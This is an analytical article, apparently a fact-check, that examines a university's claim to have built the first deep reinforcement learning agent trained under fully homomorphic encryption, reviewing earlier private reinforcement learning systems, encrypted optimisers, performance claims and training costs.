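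Giving up Adam costs little for logistic regression. Kingma and Ba found that it learned to recognise handwritten digits about as quickly as SGD with momentum when both trained such a model. Deep networks can be different. Attrapadung, Hamada and colleagues (2021), in *Adam in Private*, trained two large image-recognition networks on unencrypted data with both Adam and SGD, and counted the passes through the dataset that each needed:

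| Network and target accuracy | Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 70% | 25 passes | 107 passes |
| VGG16, 75% | 6 passes | 23 passes |
| VGG16, 80% | 8 passes | 45 passes |

Under encryption, Adam is worth using only if its advantage outweighs its extra depth. In the earlier hypothetical example, a training update took 7 levels. Adding PP-STAT's 21 levels would make it four times as deep, which would cancel most of the roughly fourfold saving in the first two rows. Depth is only a rough guide to running time, and results from image recognition may not apply to reinforcement learning. Still, the comparison shows why a version of Adam that needs less computation would be useful.

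### Running Adam on fewer weights

Another option is to keep the inverse square root but calculate it fewer times. In *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2024) adapted a small language model to a user's encrypted text with a variant of AdamW, a close relative of Adam. When they trained all the model's weights, the optimiser took longer to run than the model's main layers, partly because its inputs varied so widely that every ciphertext of weights generally had to be bootstrapped.

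They reduced the work with LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. This cut the number of ciphertexts containing trainable weights from 368 to 15. LoRA and a simpler replacement for softmax, another function that is hard to compute on encrypted data, together made training 6.94 times as fast.

*FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the same model and training procedure but reorganised the encrypted arithmetic. It cut the number of bootstrappings by a factor of 2.5 and trained the two-layer model on a batch of 16 texts in 650 seconds, about eight times as fast as the earlier system.

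LoRA needs a pretrained network, such as a language model. An agent that learns to heat one house from scratch has no trained weights to freeze.

### Adam with three servers

Attrapadung and colleagues used secure multiparty computation to run Adam without simplifying it. Their system splits each number into shares among three servers, and the user has to trust that no two of them collude. Most earlier systems for private training used SGD instead.

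Their method for the inverse square root starts by moving every input into the narrow range between 0.5 and 1. For $x = 0.00000001$, that means writing

$$x = 0.67108864 \times 2^{-26}$$

The inverse square root of $2^{-26}$ is simply $2^{13}$, or 8,192. The servers therefore only need to find $1/\sqrt{0.67108864}$, which is about 1.2207. Newton's method gets there quickly from a first guess of 1, giving 1.1645, 1.2169 and 1.2207. Multiplying by 8,192 gives about 10,000. Three rounds do the work that took about 25 without the shift. (If the power of two is odd, the answer needs an extra factor of $\sqrt{2}$, which the servers include without learning whether they did so.)

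To find the right power of two, the servers convert their shares of a number into shares of its binary digits and jointly locate the first 1, without any of them seeing it. A single server working with CKKS has no direct access to those digits. FALCON, a rival three-server system, simplified a similar calculation by revealing the power of two to the servers, which leaks the approximate size of a private number.

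The method is also accurate to at least 23 binary digits, comparable to ordinary single-precision arithmetic. Attrapadung and colleagues took 117 seconds to train a three-layer network to recognise handwritten digits, reaching 95.64% accuracy after one pass through the data. Ordinary software on unencrypted data took 17.7 seconds and reached 95.54%. FALCON took 780 seconds for 15 passes with SGD, not counting its preparatory calculations.

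The 117-second figure is for servers that share a fast local network and follow the protocol. Guarding against a server that cheats raised the time to 570 seconds. With honest servers on a slower, simulated long-distance connection, training took 4,537 seconds, or about 76 minutes, because the servers had to exchange so many messages.

The advantage was greater for larger networks. According to the published version of *Adam in Private* (2022), the system reached its accuracy targets 26 to 33 times as fast as FALCON for AlexNet, and 48 to 51 times as fast for VGG16. It was also faster than CryptGPU, which runs on powerful graphics processors, by a factor of 2.1 for AlexNet and 4.1 for VGG16. The comparison supports using Adam itself where the cryptography allows it, but a household that wants to hire a single heating provider can't use this design.

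### What UTS says about its optimiser

UTS describes an "HE-compatible Adam optimiser" for a system based on fully homomorphic encryption. The university says the researchers redesigned the learning algorithms to avoid approximating inverse square roots with high-degree polynomials on encrypted data, and "maximised learning efficiency" for the agent.

The statement that functions such as inverse square roots "typically break" under homomorphic encryption slightly overstates a real obstacle. Rho and colleagues had already trained a model with an encrypted variant of Adam in 2024, although the inverse square roots were a heavy computational burden. The value of a redesigned optimiser therefore depends on how much computation it saves and how well the agent still learns. UTS doesn't give the new update rule, its running time or the number of levels it uses, and doesn't compare the optimiser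 with encrypted SGD or earlier encrypted versions of Adam.

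## Whether it was the first

UTS announces "the world's first" DRL system enabled by FHE, and later "a world-first privacy-preserving framework for DRL using FHE". Under either wording, someone could already have made DRL private by other means. El.kz's claim is much broader because a comma before "using fully homomorphic encryption" makes FHE a detail of how the team did it rather than a condition of the claim.

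Even without the comma, "FHE-enabled" could cover an agent that only makes its decisions on encrypted data. UTS's own explanation, "AI that can learn and make decisions while users' data stays encrypted", points to the more demanding meaning, in which the agent also learns from encrypted data. So there are three claims to check:

- Nobody had made DRL private by any method.
- Nobody had combined DRL with FHE in any way.
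- Nobody had trained a DRL agent under FHE.

Earlier work disproves the claim about privacy in general and contradicts the claim about any combination of DRL with FHE. The claim about training may well be true, although a thesis from Bangladesh could overturn it.

### How the earlier systems differ

Researchers have used "private" and "encrypted" to describe very different kinds of reinforcement learning. Deep reinforcement learning requires a neural network. Several of the earlier systems instead store their estimates in a table, which suits a grid of 36 squares but not a building with ten sensors. A table is also far easier to update under encryption. The SARSA update rule needs only a few additions and multiplications, with no activation functions, gradients or optimiser.

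It also matters whether an agent learns from encrypted data or, as in encrypted inference, only makes its decisions on it.

Some systems use ciphertexts without homomorphic computation, meaning they do no arithmetic on the hidden numbers. For example, a program can feed the bytes of a ciphertext to an ordinary neural network as though they were pixels in a picture. The network then has to find patterns in what should look like noise.

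UTS describes one outside agent working on the encrypted data, while other designs divide the work among parties that each hold part of the data or part of the key.

### Two companies and an encrypted table

Private reinforcement learning is about two decades old. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Sakuma, Kobayashi and Wright (2008) considered companies that would profit from a policy learned from their combined data but don't want to show each other their records. In one of their examples, two firms have separate histories of which customers received a catalogue and what those customers bought.

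Their method keeps the table of Q-values encrypted while the companies update it. The encryption is only partially homomorphic. It can add hidden numbers, and multiply a hidden number by a known one, but it can't multiply two hidden numbers. That is almost enough for SARSA, which changes an estimate $Q$ by

$$\alpha\,(r + \gamma Q' - Q)$$

where $Q'$ is the estimate for the next state and action. Company B receives the Q-values encrypted under company A's key. B knows its own reward $r$ and the settings $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, so every multiplication has at least one known factor.

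The scheme works with whole numbers, which makes fractions awkward. To take invented figures, let $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $r = 2$, $Q = 3$ and $Q' = 4$. The estimate should change by $0.5 \times (2 + 3.6 - 3) = 1.3$. The companies write the reward and the Q-values in thousandths, as 2000, 3000 and 4000, and multiply the coefficients by 100. B then computes, without decrypting the Q-values,

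$$50 \times 2000 + 45 \times 4000 - 50 \times 3000 = 130{,}000$$

This is 100 times too large, and the encryption scheme can't divide. So the two companies run a separate protocol, *secure function evaluation*, which lets them calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. It returns an encrypted 1300, which stands for 1.3. A similar protocol finds the largest Q-value when the agent picks its best action.

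Sakuma and colleagues tested this on a walk along 40 positions, where the agent can step forwards or backwards and earns a reward only at the far end. Company A learned for 15,000 steps and then company B for another 15,000. When exploration was random, agents trained with the private method reached the goal in all 30 trials, in an average of 40 steps, as did agents trained with ordinary learning on pooled data. Agents that learned only from their own company's half reached it in 8 of 30 trials.

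The private method took 4,710 seconds, compared with 0.9 seconds for ordinary learning. When the agent mostly chose its best-known action, the time rose to 33,600 seconds because each choice needed a private comparison. Secure function evaluation alone, without homomorphic encryption, would have taken more than 7 million seconds, or 81 days.

In another test, two factories with private backlogs had to decide when to pass jobs to each other. Each factory held half of the decryption key, so neither could decrypt anything alone. The private method again matched learning on pooled data, but it took about ten days instead of five seconds.

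The 2008 system by Sakuma and colleagues learned accurately on encrypted values 17 years before the UTS article. But it used a table, two cooperating parties and partially homomorphic encryption, so it doesn't contradict any claim about FHE or deep networks. Sakuma and colleagues use "DRL" for *distributed* reinforcement learning, as does *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of security and privacy, when describing their work. Someone searching for early work on private deep reinforcement learning could easily mistake the 2008 system for a deep one.

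Sakuma and colleagues also did not claim to be the first to consider privacy in reinforcement learning. They cite a 2005 method by Zhang and Makedon, which did not guarantee the best policy. Others later applied cryptography to Q-learning. Miyajima, Shigei and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Preserving Q-learning in the Analog Model for Secure Multiparty Computation*, had several parties share the computation. Liu, Deng and colleagues, in *Privacy-preserving reinforcement learning design for patient-centric dynamic treatment regimes*, designed Preyer, a system that works out how to adjust a patient's treatment over time without revealing sensitive information to unauthorised parties.

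### Private deep agents without FHE

One counterexample would disprove the broad claim in the press, and *A Privacy-preserving Distributed Training Framework for Cooperative Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) comes close to being one. The framework is for businesses that each have too little data to train a good recommendation agent. It borrows from federated learning, so the businesses exchange weights and gradients instead of raw data.

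This protection is arguably weak, since gradients can leak information too. *Privacy-Engineered Value Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with that problem in a team of deep agents that learn to cooperate without revealing their experience to one another. During each update, the agents need the sum of several private numbers, which they compute by splitting each number into shares, as in secure multiparty computation. The system also adds noise for differential privacy. In battles from the computer game StarCraft, the private team won about 80% as often as the ordinary version.

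In 2023, the survey listed differential privacy and cryptography as the most popular ways to protect an agent's states and actions, so UTS did not develop the first such method. El.kz's version of the claim is wrong, though the university did not make quite the same claim.

### FHE arrives, with tables

Two groups combined reinforcement learning with FHE in 2020. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning Using Homomorphic Encryption in Cloud Computing Infrastructures*, Park, Kim and Lim proposed a framework in which users send only ciphertexts to a cloud platform, which computes on them without decrypting them. The encryption is based on learning with errors, the same family of problems that CKKS relies on. Their abstract describes the system as reinforcement learning and doesn't mention a neural network. This framework would refute UTS's claim to be first if the claim didn't include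 the word "deep".

In 2020, Suh and Tanaka built an encrypted SARSA system that learned to balance a pole. The client chooses the actions and sends the cloud only the encrypted numbers that the SARSA rule needs. Because the client looks up the table entries itself, it never has to send the states, even in encrypted form. Encryption changed the Q-values by at most 0.0063%.

Suh and Tanaka also considered the case where the cloud takes longer to update an estimate than the agent takes to act. While the cloud is updating the estimates for a state, their method discards any new data about that state. They proved that the agent still converges on the best policy, as long as it keeps exploring and gradually shifts towards its best-known actions.

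Although this work's title mentions FHE, the experiment did no bootstrapping. Each fresh ciphertext had enough levels for an update, after which the client decrypted the result and encrypted new values for the next one. Suh and Tanaka returned to the subject in 2021 and more accurately called their encryption "leveled". They ran three learning rules, including SARSA, on a 36-square grid with a goal and three traps, and the encryption errors stayed very small.

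They also extended their proof about errors to a client that updates one state at a time. If it takes up to $M$ updates to cover every state, the limit on the final error becomes $M\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error that encryption adds in an update. With $M = 100$, the limit is a hundred times the earlier one, though still small if $\varepsilon$ is tiny. In future work, they wanted to develop encrypted reinforcement learning that doesn't need the client to keep decrypting, and to experiment with deep Q-learning.

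In 2025, Suh and colleagues removed the regular decryptions, but still without using a neural network. Suh and Tanaka first examined methods that avoid comparisons and tested one, Z-learning, under the CKKS encryption scheme in a small grid world. Suh and colleagues then ran a related method with ciphertext bootstrapping, which let the server work alone from start to finish.

This method gives the agent a default policy, such as choosing at random, and charges it for departing from that policy. Let $V(x)$ be the lowest expected total cost from state $x$, and let $\lambda$ set how heavy the charge is. The *desirability* of the state is $z(x) = e^{-V(x)/\lambda}$. Written this way, the minimum in the usual equation becomes a sum:

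$$z(x) = \sum_u b(u|x)\; e^{-C(x,u)/\lambda}\; z(x')$$

Here $b(u|x)$ is the default probability of action $u$, $C(x,u)$ is its cost, and $x'$ is the state it leads to. The goal has a desirability of 1.

Suppose a room is cold, and the task ends when it is warm. Heating warms it in one step, while waiting leaves it cold. Either action costs 1, the default policy is a coin toss, and $\lambda = 1$. Then

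$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-1}(1 + z)$$

The server starts from $z = 1$ and puts each answer back into the formula, getting 0.368, 0.252, 0.230 and 0.226, approaching about 0.225. Each round takes only one multiplication and one addition, because the client works out the constant $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-1}$ before encrypting it. The client decrypts the final value and calculates the probability of heating as $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-1}/0.225$, or about 82%. Without a penalty for leaving the default policy, the agent would always heat.

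This brings the server considerably closer to working unaided, but the client must already know the environment. The client sends the server an encrypted model of where every action leads and what penalty it carries, and the method assumes that the outcome of each action is certain. The agent in UTS's loop instead learns from the results of its actions.

The experiments by Suh and colleagues were also tiny, with three or seven states besides the goal. Average times per round ranged from 8 seconds to 34 minutes, even though the encryption used dimensions of 128 to 1,024, compared with at least 8,192 in their 2021 system. They considered the choice of secure settings outside the scope of their work and left methods beyond tables for future research.

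### Deep agents that receive ciphertexts

By 2021, Jesu, Darvariu and colleagues had already trained a deep reinforcement learning agent on encrypted states (*Reinforcement Learning on Encrypted Data*), but without homomorphic encryption. Their agent, a deep Q-network, moved through empty square rooms of 5×5 to 16×16 tiles. At each step, their program shrank the picture of the room to one pixel per tile, encrypted it, and gave the ciphertext to the network as an image. The network's weights and the rewards were not encrypted.

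They encrypted the pictures with AES, a standard cipher, in two modes. In the mode called ECB, the same data always produces the same ciphertext. With it, the agent did about as well as with readable pictures. In the 8×8 room, for example, the final reward averaged 0.955 in both cases. The mode called CBC adds randomness, so the same picture looks different every time. The average reward in that room then fell to about 0.61, which was still better than acting at random. (The agent may simply have learned which moves tend to help in any position.)

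The ECB result is less impressive than it sounds, because a network can memorise which move to make for each ciphertext without extracting any meaning from it. This works only if exactly the same states recur, and whoever runs the agent can see when they do. The network also loses its main advantage over a table. An encrypted 18.0 °C looks nothing like an encrypted 18.1 °C, so what the agent learns about one doesn't help with the other.

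Jesu and colleagues ran into this problem in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The state has eight numbers, and rounding each to one of 256 levels still leaves $2^{64}$ possible states. No agent succeeded with encrypted data. Encryption may not be the only cause, since the agent with readable data also went wrong after learning for a while.

They also considered CKKS, but encrypting a state with it took a hundred to a thousand times as long as shuffling the pixels, while AES added almost no time. They judged homomorphic encryption unrealistic for reinforcement learning on ordinary hardware and left it out of the training experiments. So their work used a deep agent and encrypted inputs, but did no calculation on the hidden numbers.

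Aggarwal, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) combined DRL and FHE much more closely in *Enhancing Privacy and Security of Autonomous UAV Navigation*. They wanted to protect the video that a drone's camera sends over a wireless network, for instance in border protection or disaster response. Their system runs a navigation model on the encrypted images, with what they describe as negligible loss in performance. They use FHE for inference and don't describe any encrypted training. Suh and colleagues also cite a 2024 controller for industrial processes that others trained with DRL and then ran under homomorphic encryption.

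These systems contradict the claim that nobody had combined DRL with FHE in any way, but not the claim about training. The BRAC University thesis might contradict that second claim.

*Implementation of real-time learning on homomorphically encrypted visual inputs* compares its two deep agents with ordinary agents that have identical parameters. One of the deep agents is trained on plain data and does the same sort of job as the drone system. The other "operates fully on encrypted space". This contrast suggests that the second agent learns from encrypted data as well as acting on it. If it learns by updating its weights homomorphically, it is the kind of system that UTS says nobody had built.

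The agent might instead send intermediate values back to the user for decryption, or learn from ciphertexts as raw inputs, as in the experiments of Jesu and colleagues. Learning from raw ciphertexts fits less well with the agent's encrypted actions, because an ordinary network produces readable actions. The thesis abstract also refers to homomorphic encryption without the word "fully", so the scheme may be more limited.

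There is also a 2025 proposal to train reinforcement learning systems built on language models entirely under CKKS. The UTS article dates from the same year, so the proposal may not have come first even if it works as described.

### Which claim holds up

The table compares the systems that handle encrypted data. The UTS row follows the university's description.

| System | Network or table | What runs on encrypted data | Type of computation | Who computes |
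|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakuma and colleagues, 2008 | Table | Training and choosing actions | Partially homomorphic, plus secure function evaluation | Two parties |
| Park and colleagues, 2020 | No network mentioned | Reinforcement learning on users' data | FHE | A cloud platform |
| Suh and Tanaka, 2020 | Table | Training updates only | CKKS, no bootstrapping | A server and the client |
| Suh and Tanaka, 2021 | Table | Training updates only | CKKS, no bootstrapping | A server and the client |
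| Suh and Tanaka, 2025 | Table | Training | CKKS | A server |
| Suh and colleagues, 2025 | Table | Planning from an encrypted model | CKKS with bootstrapping | A server |
| Jesu and colleagues, 2021 | Network | Training, with ciphertexts as raw inputs | Not homomorphic | A single agent |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024 | Network | Decisions only | FHE | A single agent |
| BRAC University thesis, agent trained on plain data | Network | Decisions only | Homomorphic | A cloud agent |
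| BRAC University thesis, fully encrypted agent | Network | Decisions and apparently training | Homomorphic | A cloud agent |
| UTS | Network | Training and decisions | FHE | An outside agent |

Apart from the fully encrypted agent in the thesis, no earlier system in the table has a neural network that trains through homomorphic computation. This supports the view that UTS was first, as do specialists' descriptions of the gap. Suh and Tanaka named neural networks as a natural next step in 2020 and deep Q-learning in 2021. In June 2025, Suh and colleagues were still looking for ways to go beyond table-based learning. Among the closest earlier work they listed, they found encrypted training only in Suh and Tanaka's two table-based systems.

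Encrypted training of deep networks was very new. In June 2025, Pirillo and Colombo called *ReBoot* the first framework to train deep neural networks fully under encryption without involving the user during training. It learned from images and tabular data labelled with the correct answers. If they were right, nobody had much time to build a reinforcement learning version before UTS did. But their claim depends on how its terms are defined, because Rho and colleagues had already adapted a small language model to encrypted text in 2024.

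In this field, failing to find earlier work is weak evidence that none exists. Jesu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no reinforcement learning that operates directly on ciphertexts, but Sakuma and colleagues had published such a system 13 years earlier, and two more appeared in 2020. The 2025 paper by Suh and colleagues cites neither Sakuma and colleagues nor the 2020 framework by Park and colleagues. Cryptographers, control engineers and machine learning researchers publish in different places, and few are likely to search university repositories for theses.

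UTS was probably among the first to train a deep reinforcement learning agent under homomorphic encryption, and may have been the first. The evidence isn't strong enough to call it the "world's first". In its statement, the university names no earlier system and doesn't say what would count as one. The most useful addition would be a comparison with the BRAC University agent, particularly on whether that agent's weights were encrypted during training and with which scheme.

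It is also unclear whether the encryption is fully homomorphic, because the server may rely on the user for fresh ciphertexts instead of bootstrapping its own. If so, the system would resemble the one Suh and Tanaka built in 2020, but with a neural network and an encrypted optimiser in place of their table. It would still be a substantial advance, but "leveled" would describe the encryption better than "fully homomorphic".

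## What "within 10%" means, and what encrypted training costs

A prospective user cares more about how well the agent performs and what it costs to train than about whether it was first. UTS gives one performance figure, saying the encrypted model "performs within 10% accuracy of standard, unencrypted techniques". It gives no figures for the cost of training.

### One percentage, several readings

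Accuracy normally means the share of answers that are correct, which suits a network that labels photographs because each photograph has a correct label. An agent that controls heating has no set of correct answers to be checked against. Researchers usually score reinforcement learning by the total reward an agent collects or by how often it completes its task, and UTS doesn't say which of these it means by "accuracy".

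If the measure is total reward and an ordinary agent scores 500, the encrypted agent scores at least 450. If the measure is success rate and the ordinary agent succeeds 90% of the time, the encrypted agent's rate could be as low as 81% if the 10% is relative, or 80% if it means ten percentage points. Either way, the failure rate could roughly double, from 10% to about 20%. The two readings differ more when the ordinary agent succeeds only 50% of the time, where the lower limits are 45% and 40%.

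A score of 450 against 500 can also reflect a large difference in learning. If an agent that acts at random scores 400, ordinary training added 100 points and encrypted training added only 50. A household would need to compare the encrypted agent with its existing thermostat. If the home uses 100 units of energy a week with the thermostat and 92 with an ordinary learning agent, an encrypted agent that uses 10% more than the ordinary one would use about 101. The household would be better off keeping the thermostat.

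Percentages of a reward also have the weakness that they depend on where the scale starts. In the earlier heating example, the better plan scored −2 over three hours, so an agent that does 10% worse scores −2.2. Adding one point to the reward for every hour, whatever the agent does, doesn't change which plan is best, but the scores become 1 and 0.8, a gap of 20%. Adding ten points an hour instead makes them 28 and 27.8, a gap of less than 1%.

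Even true accuracy can mislead. *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, by Yvonne Zhou and colleagues, reports a test of two private training methods on data about credit card customers, some of whom defaulted. The resulting models had similar accuracy, 77.99% and 76.76%. But the first ranked a defaulter above a non-defaulter 68.85% of the time, while the second did so 55.61% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

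Finally, "within 10%" could describe an average or a worst case. An agent that matches ordinary training on three tasks and falls 40% short on a fourth is 10% short on average. The result is much stronger if 10% is the largest gap on any task.

### Where a gap could come from

The "standard, unencrypted techniques" in UTS's comparison could be the team's own redesigned algorithm running on readable data, in which case the gap measures only the errors that encryption adds. They could also be an ordinary agent trained with the standard Adam optimizer, in which case the gap also includes any performance lost through the changes the team made to suit the encryption.

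Experiments on fixed datasets help separate these effects, but none of them tested the UTS system, which learns by trial and error and uses its own version of Adam.

Pirillo and Colombo made both comparisons for *ReBoot*, their system for training networks under CKKS. They first trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, once on encrypted data and once with the same algorithm on readable data. Averaged over three runs, the training accuracy was identical. The encrypted weights lost precision at the first bootstrapping, but the precision then levelled off. Encryption itself therefore cost this network nothing measurable. (Having shown this, they ran their other accuracy tests on readable data to save time, so most of their published scores come from the encryption-friendly algorithm and not from encrypted runs.)

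In ordinary training, the error at the network's output passes backwards through every layer, and each layer adds to the multiplicative depth. *ReBoot* instead attaches a small classifier to each hidden layer, and the layer learns only from that classifier's errors. By Pirillo and Colombo's formula, this reduces the depth by two levels in a network with two hidden layers and by 22 in one with ten. They also used gradient descent with momentum instead of adaptive optimisers such as Adam, most of which they consider incompatible with homomorphic encryption.

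*ReBoot*'s results ranged from 2.8 percentage points worse than ordinary networks of the same size, on old-style Japanese characters, to about 4 points better, on pictures of clothing. The 4-point lead probably overstates how well *ReBoot* performs. On the clothing pictures, the ordinary network scored 85.09% with one hidden layer but only 82.27% with two, which suggests that its training settings were poor. The UTS comparison likewise depends on how carefully the team tuned the ordinary agent, since a poorly tuned one would make the encrypted agent look better.

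A gap can also appear when someone stops encrypted training early because it is slow. *Privacy-Preserving CNN Training with Transfer Learning* (Chiang, 2025) shows an extreme case. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is designed for images.) Transfer learning starts from an already trained network, which here turned each image of a digit into 401 numbers. The server trained only a new final layer on those numbers under encryption. Without bootstrapping, the ciphertexts had enough levels for only two updates, and precision reached 21.49%, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits. A simulation on readable data gave consistent results, so the problem was too little training rather than faulty encrypted arithmetic.

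Would more training always close the gap? Zhou and colleagues prove a limit for simple models whose loss has a single valley. Let $f$ be the true loss, $w$ the weights after approximate training and $w^*$ the best possible weights. Then

$$f(w) - f(w^*) \;\le\; 2\alpha + \frac{(\rho + \zeta)^2}{2\mu}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest possible difference between the approximate loss and the true loss, and $\zeta$ is the same bound for the gradient. The constant $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves. Only $\rho$ shrinks with further training, and halving it takes four times as many updates.

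As an example with invented numbers, let $\mu = 1$, $\alpha = 0.01$, and $\zeta = \rho = 0.1$. The loss is then at most 0.04 above the best possible. Quadrupling the number of updates lowers this bound to about 0.031, but training alone cannot lower it below 0.025. Lowering it further requires better polynomials, which usually have a higher degree and use more levels.

The theorem doesn't cover a system like the one at UTS, because a deep network's loss has many local minima and a reinforcement learning agent's training target changes as it learns. But the same trade-off probably applies in some form. If the 10% gap comes mostly from approximations, running the agent for longer won't remove it.

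### What someone would need to judge the figure

The UTS statement omits the following:

- the tasks the agent learned, and the size of its network
- the number of training runs, and how much their results varied
- the time for each decision and each update, and the hardware
- the memory the server needed
- the amount of data that passed between the user and the server
- the security level and the encryption settings

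The number of runs matters because training starts from random weights, and some starting weights lead to better results than others. On the clothing pictures, Pirillo and Colombo trained each three-layer network ten times. *ReBoot* averaged 86.64% and the ordinary network 86.25%, but the ordinary network's scores had a spread of 5.81 points. A single run of each network could have shown a large gap in *ReBoot*'s favour or a modest one against it. Reinforcement learning tends to vary more, since an agent that starts badly also collects worse data.

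A small test set has a similar effect. In *Privacy-Preserving Covert Communication Using Encrypted Wearable Gesture Recognition*, Heya and Arefin (2026) trained a network to tell which of four letters someone wearing a smartwatch had drawn in the air. The best accuracy was 94.44% with ordinary training and 92.59% with private training. Those percentages match 51 and 50 correct answers out of 54, a tenth of the 540 gestures they recorded. If the test set was that size, the two results differ by one gesture.

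Security settings can greatly affect the speed of encrypted training. Cryptographers aim for 128-bit security, which means the best known attack would take about $2^{128}$ steps. According to Pirillo and Colombo, two earlier systems for encrypted training used only 80 bits, which allowed smaller and faster ciphertexts. An attack on 80-bit encryption takes about 280 trillion times fewer steps. Zhou and colleagues timed their own method with two sizes of ciphertext. An update took 58 seconds with polynomials of 32,768 coefficients and 351 seconds with 131,072, the size they list as having 128-bit security. The processors also differed, so the larger ciphertexts may not account for the entire slowdown. A running time from UTS would therefore be hard to interpret without the security level.

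Encryption greatly increases the amount of data sent. Chiang's client sends the server six ciphertexts, each with two polynomials of 65,536 coefficients and up to 990 bits per coefficient. That is about 97 megabytes for 128 small images, compared with about 0.1 megabytes for the same images as ordinary greyscale files. In the UTS loop, the user sends new data in every round.

### What an update costs

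The table brings together the performance of the four systems. An update is one change to the weights.

| System | What it learned | Private or encryption-friendly result | Ordinary result | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirillo and Colombo, one hidden layer | Ten handwritten digits | 94.61% | 94.58% | 190 seconds per update | 76 GB |
| Chiang | Ten handwritten digits, final layer only | 21.49% after two updates | Consistent in simulation | About 11 minutes per update | 18 GB |
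| Zhou and colleagues | Telling a 3 from an 8 | 93.97%, with differential privacy | At most 1.82% better across the datasets, also with differential privacy | 351 to 567 seconds per update at 128-bit security | Not given |
| Heya and Arefin | Four wrist gestures | 92.59% | 94.44% | 322 seconds for all training | Not given |

The gesture system is by far the fastest, but it mainly uses secret sharing between several parties, as in secure multiparty computation. It can compare private numbers directly, so it doesn't need to replace the activation function with a polynomial. Its training still took 115 times as long as the ordinary network's, which took 2.8 seconds on the same computer. The slowdown would probably be much larger on a single outside server running FHE, which is the setup UTS describes.

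*ReBoot* gives a better idea of how much time and memory such a server would need. Its smallest network in the table has one hidden layer of 32 neurons, units that each add up weighted inputs. Updating it took just over three minutes on a workstation with two server processors. Bootstrapping accounts for up to 86% of the update time. The encrypted weights occupy only 52 megabytes, but training needed 76 gigabytes of memory at its peak. With three hidden layers, the peak rose to 214 gigabytes, far more than a household computer has.

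Packing puts many weights into one ciphertext, so widening a layer adds almost no time to an update until the weights no longer fit into the ciphertext's slots. A network with a single hidden neuron took 198 seconds per update, slightly more than the one with 32. The next size of ciphertext has polynomials twice as long, which more than doubles the time per update. Pirillo and Colombo's two-layer network needed the longer polynomials, and each update took about 630 seconds.

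A reinforcement learning agent may need many updates. Even the 40-position walk that Sakuma and colleagues used in 2008 took 30,000 steps. If each step required one update at *ReBoot*'s 190 seconds, learning that walk would take 66 days. Mihara's more recent system, which runs on a graphics card, averaged about 2.9 seconds per update for a different small network. At that speed, 30,000 updates would take roughly a day. Published systems differ so much in speed that knowing the UTS agent uses FHE isn't enough to work out its running time.

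Adding differential privacy can multiply the computation required. The usual method limits the size of each example's gradient, which under encryption involves comparisons, square roots and divisions, and brings the depth of an update to 24. Zhou and colleagues reduce the depth to 9 by replacing this step with a term in the loss that rises steeply as the weights approach a maximum size. The term keeps the weights small, which keeps the inputs to the polynomials within a known range and so limits how much one example can affect the update.

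The data owner generates the random noise, encrypts it, and sends it to the server, which adds it to the gradients. On the digits, with ten processor threads at 128-bit security, an update took 567 seconds instead of 7,997. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the usual method at a privacy setting of $\varepsilon = 1$. The largest speedup was about 15-fold, on the credit card data.

The known range is arguably the more important result for anyone training on encrypted data. In one of their tests with the usual method, a square-root polynomial designed for inputs from 0 to 10 made training on the digits diverge after ten updates. An engineer working with readable data would see this and choose a wider range, but a server working with encrypted data can't. Their guarantee applies to models whose loss has a single valley, and the University of Maryland describes deep networks as the team's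 next challenge. UTS doesn't say how its agent keeps values in range, or whether it needs to.

### Self-driving cars and generative AI

UTS introduces deep reinforcement learning as a technique behind self-driving cars and "the decision-making behind Generative AI". This describes the field in general, and UTS doesn't claim to have tested either application, but a reader could easily conclude that encrypted versions are nearly ready.

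A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, so it needs quick decisions. The gesture system, which used secret sharing and a tiny network with 96 inputs, took 6 milliseconds per decision on a powerful desktop computer and 172 milliseconds on a very small one. The car would move 8 centimetres in the first case and 2.4 metres in the second. One FHE system needed 255 seconds to classify a single image, in which time the car would travel three and a half kilometres. Sending ciphertexts over a mobile connection would add to the delay, and the car would need a safe fallback whenever the connection dropped.

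A 10% gap would also be hard to accept in a self-driving car. If an ordinary agent completes 99% of its trips without human intervention, a relative drop of 10% lowers that to 89.1%, and about eleven times as many trips need intervention. Safety depends on rare failures, which an average score measures poorly.

Encrypted training is more plausible than encrypted driving. A car company could send encrypted driving records to an outside server, decrypt the finished network and install it in its cars. The network would run there at normal speed, so the server could take minutes over each update during training. However, the company would need a method that learns from existing records, and UTS describes an agent whose decisions the user applies during training. A driving network that processes camera images is also far larger than any of the networks in the table and would need many more updates.

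With generative AI, the main obstacle is the size of the model. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes a system that runs GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million weights, on encrypted text. Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The system cut the number of bootstrappings per token from 11,751 to 1,072, which reduced the time per token from 4,715 seconds to 544 on high-end graphics processors. Processing the prompt takes another 4,630 seconds, so an answer of 100 tokens would take about 16 hours. The approximations also cause the encrypted model to produce a different token than the ordinary model would at some steps.

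Larger models can run faster with other software and hardware. Themis, an open-source system, takes about 366 seconds to run Llama 3 8B on an encrypted 128-token input using one graphics processor. This time is calculated from its 4.51-fold speedup over an earlier system, which took 1,651.9 seconds. But both Themis and the GPT-2 system only run models that have already been trained.

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a person or program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights. The encrypted GPT-2 takes 16 hours per answer, so it would need about 18 years to write 10,000 answers one after another, before the algorithm adjusted any weights. A company could run many servers in parallel, but its costs would rise accordingly. It could also use LoRA to train fewer weights, but even the faster of the two encrypted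 LoRA systems described earlier took almost 11 minutes per batch on a model with only two layers.

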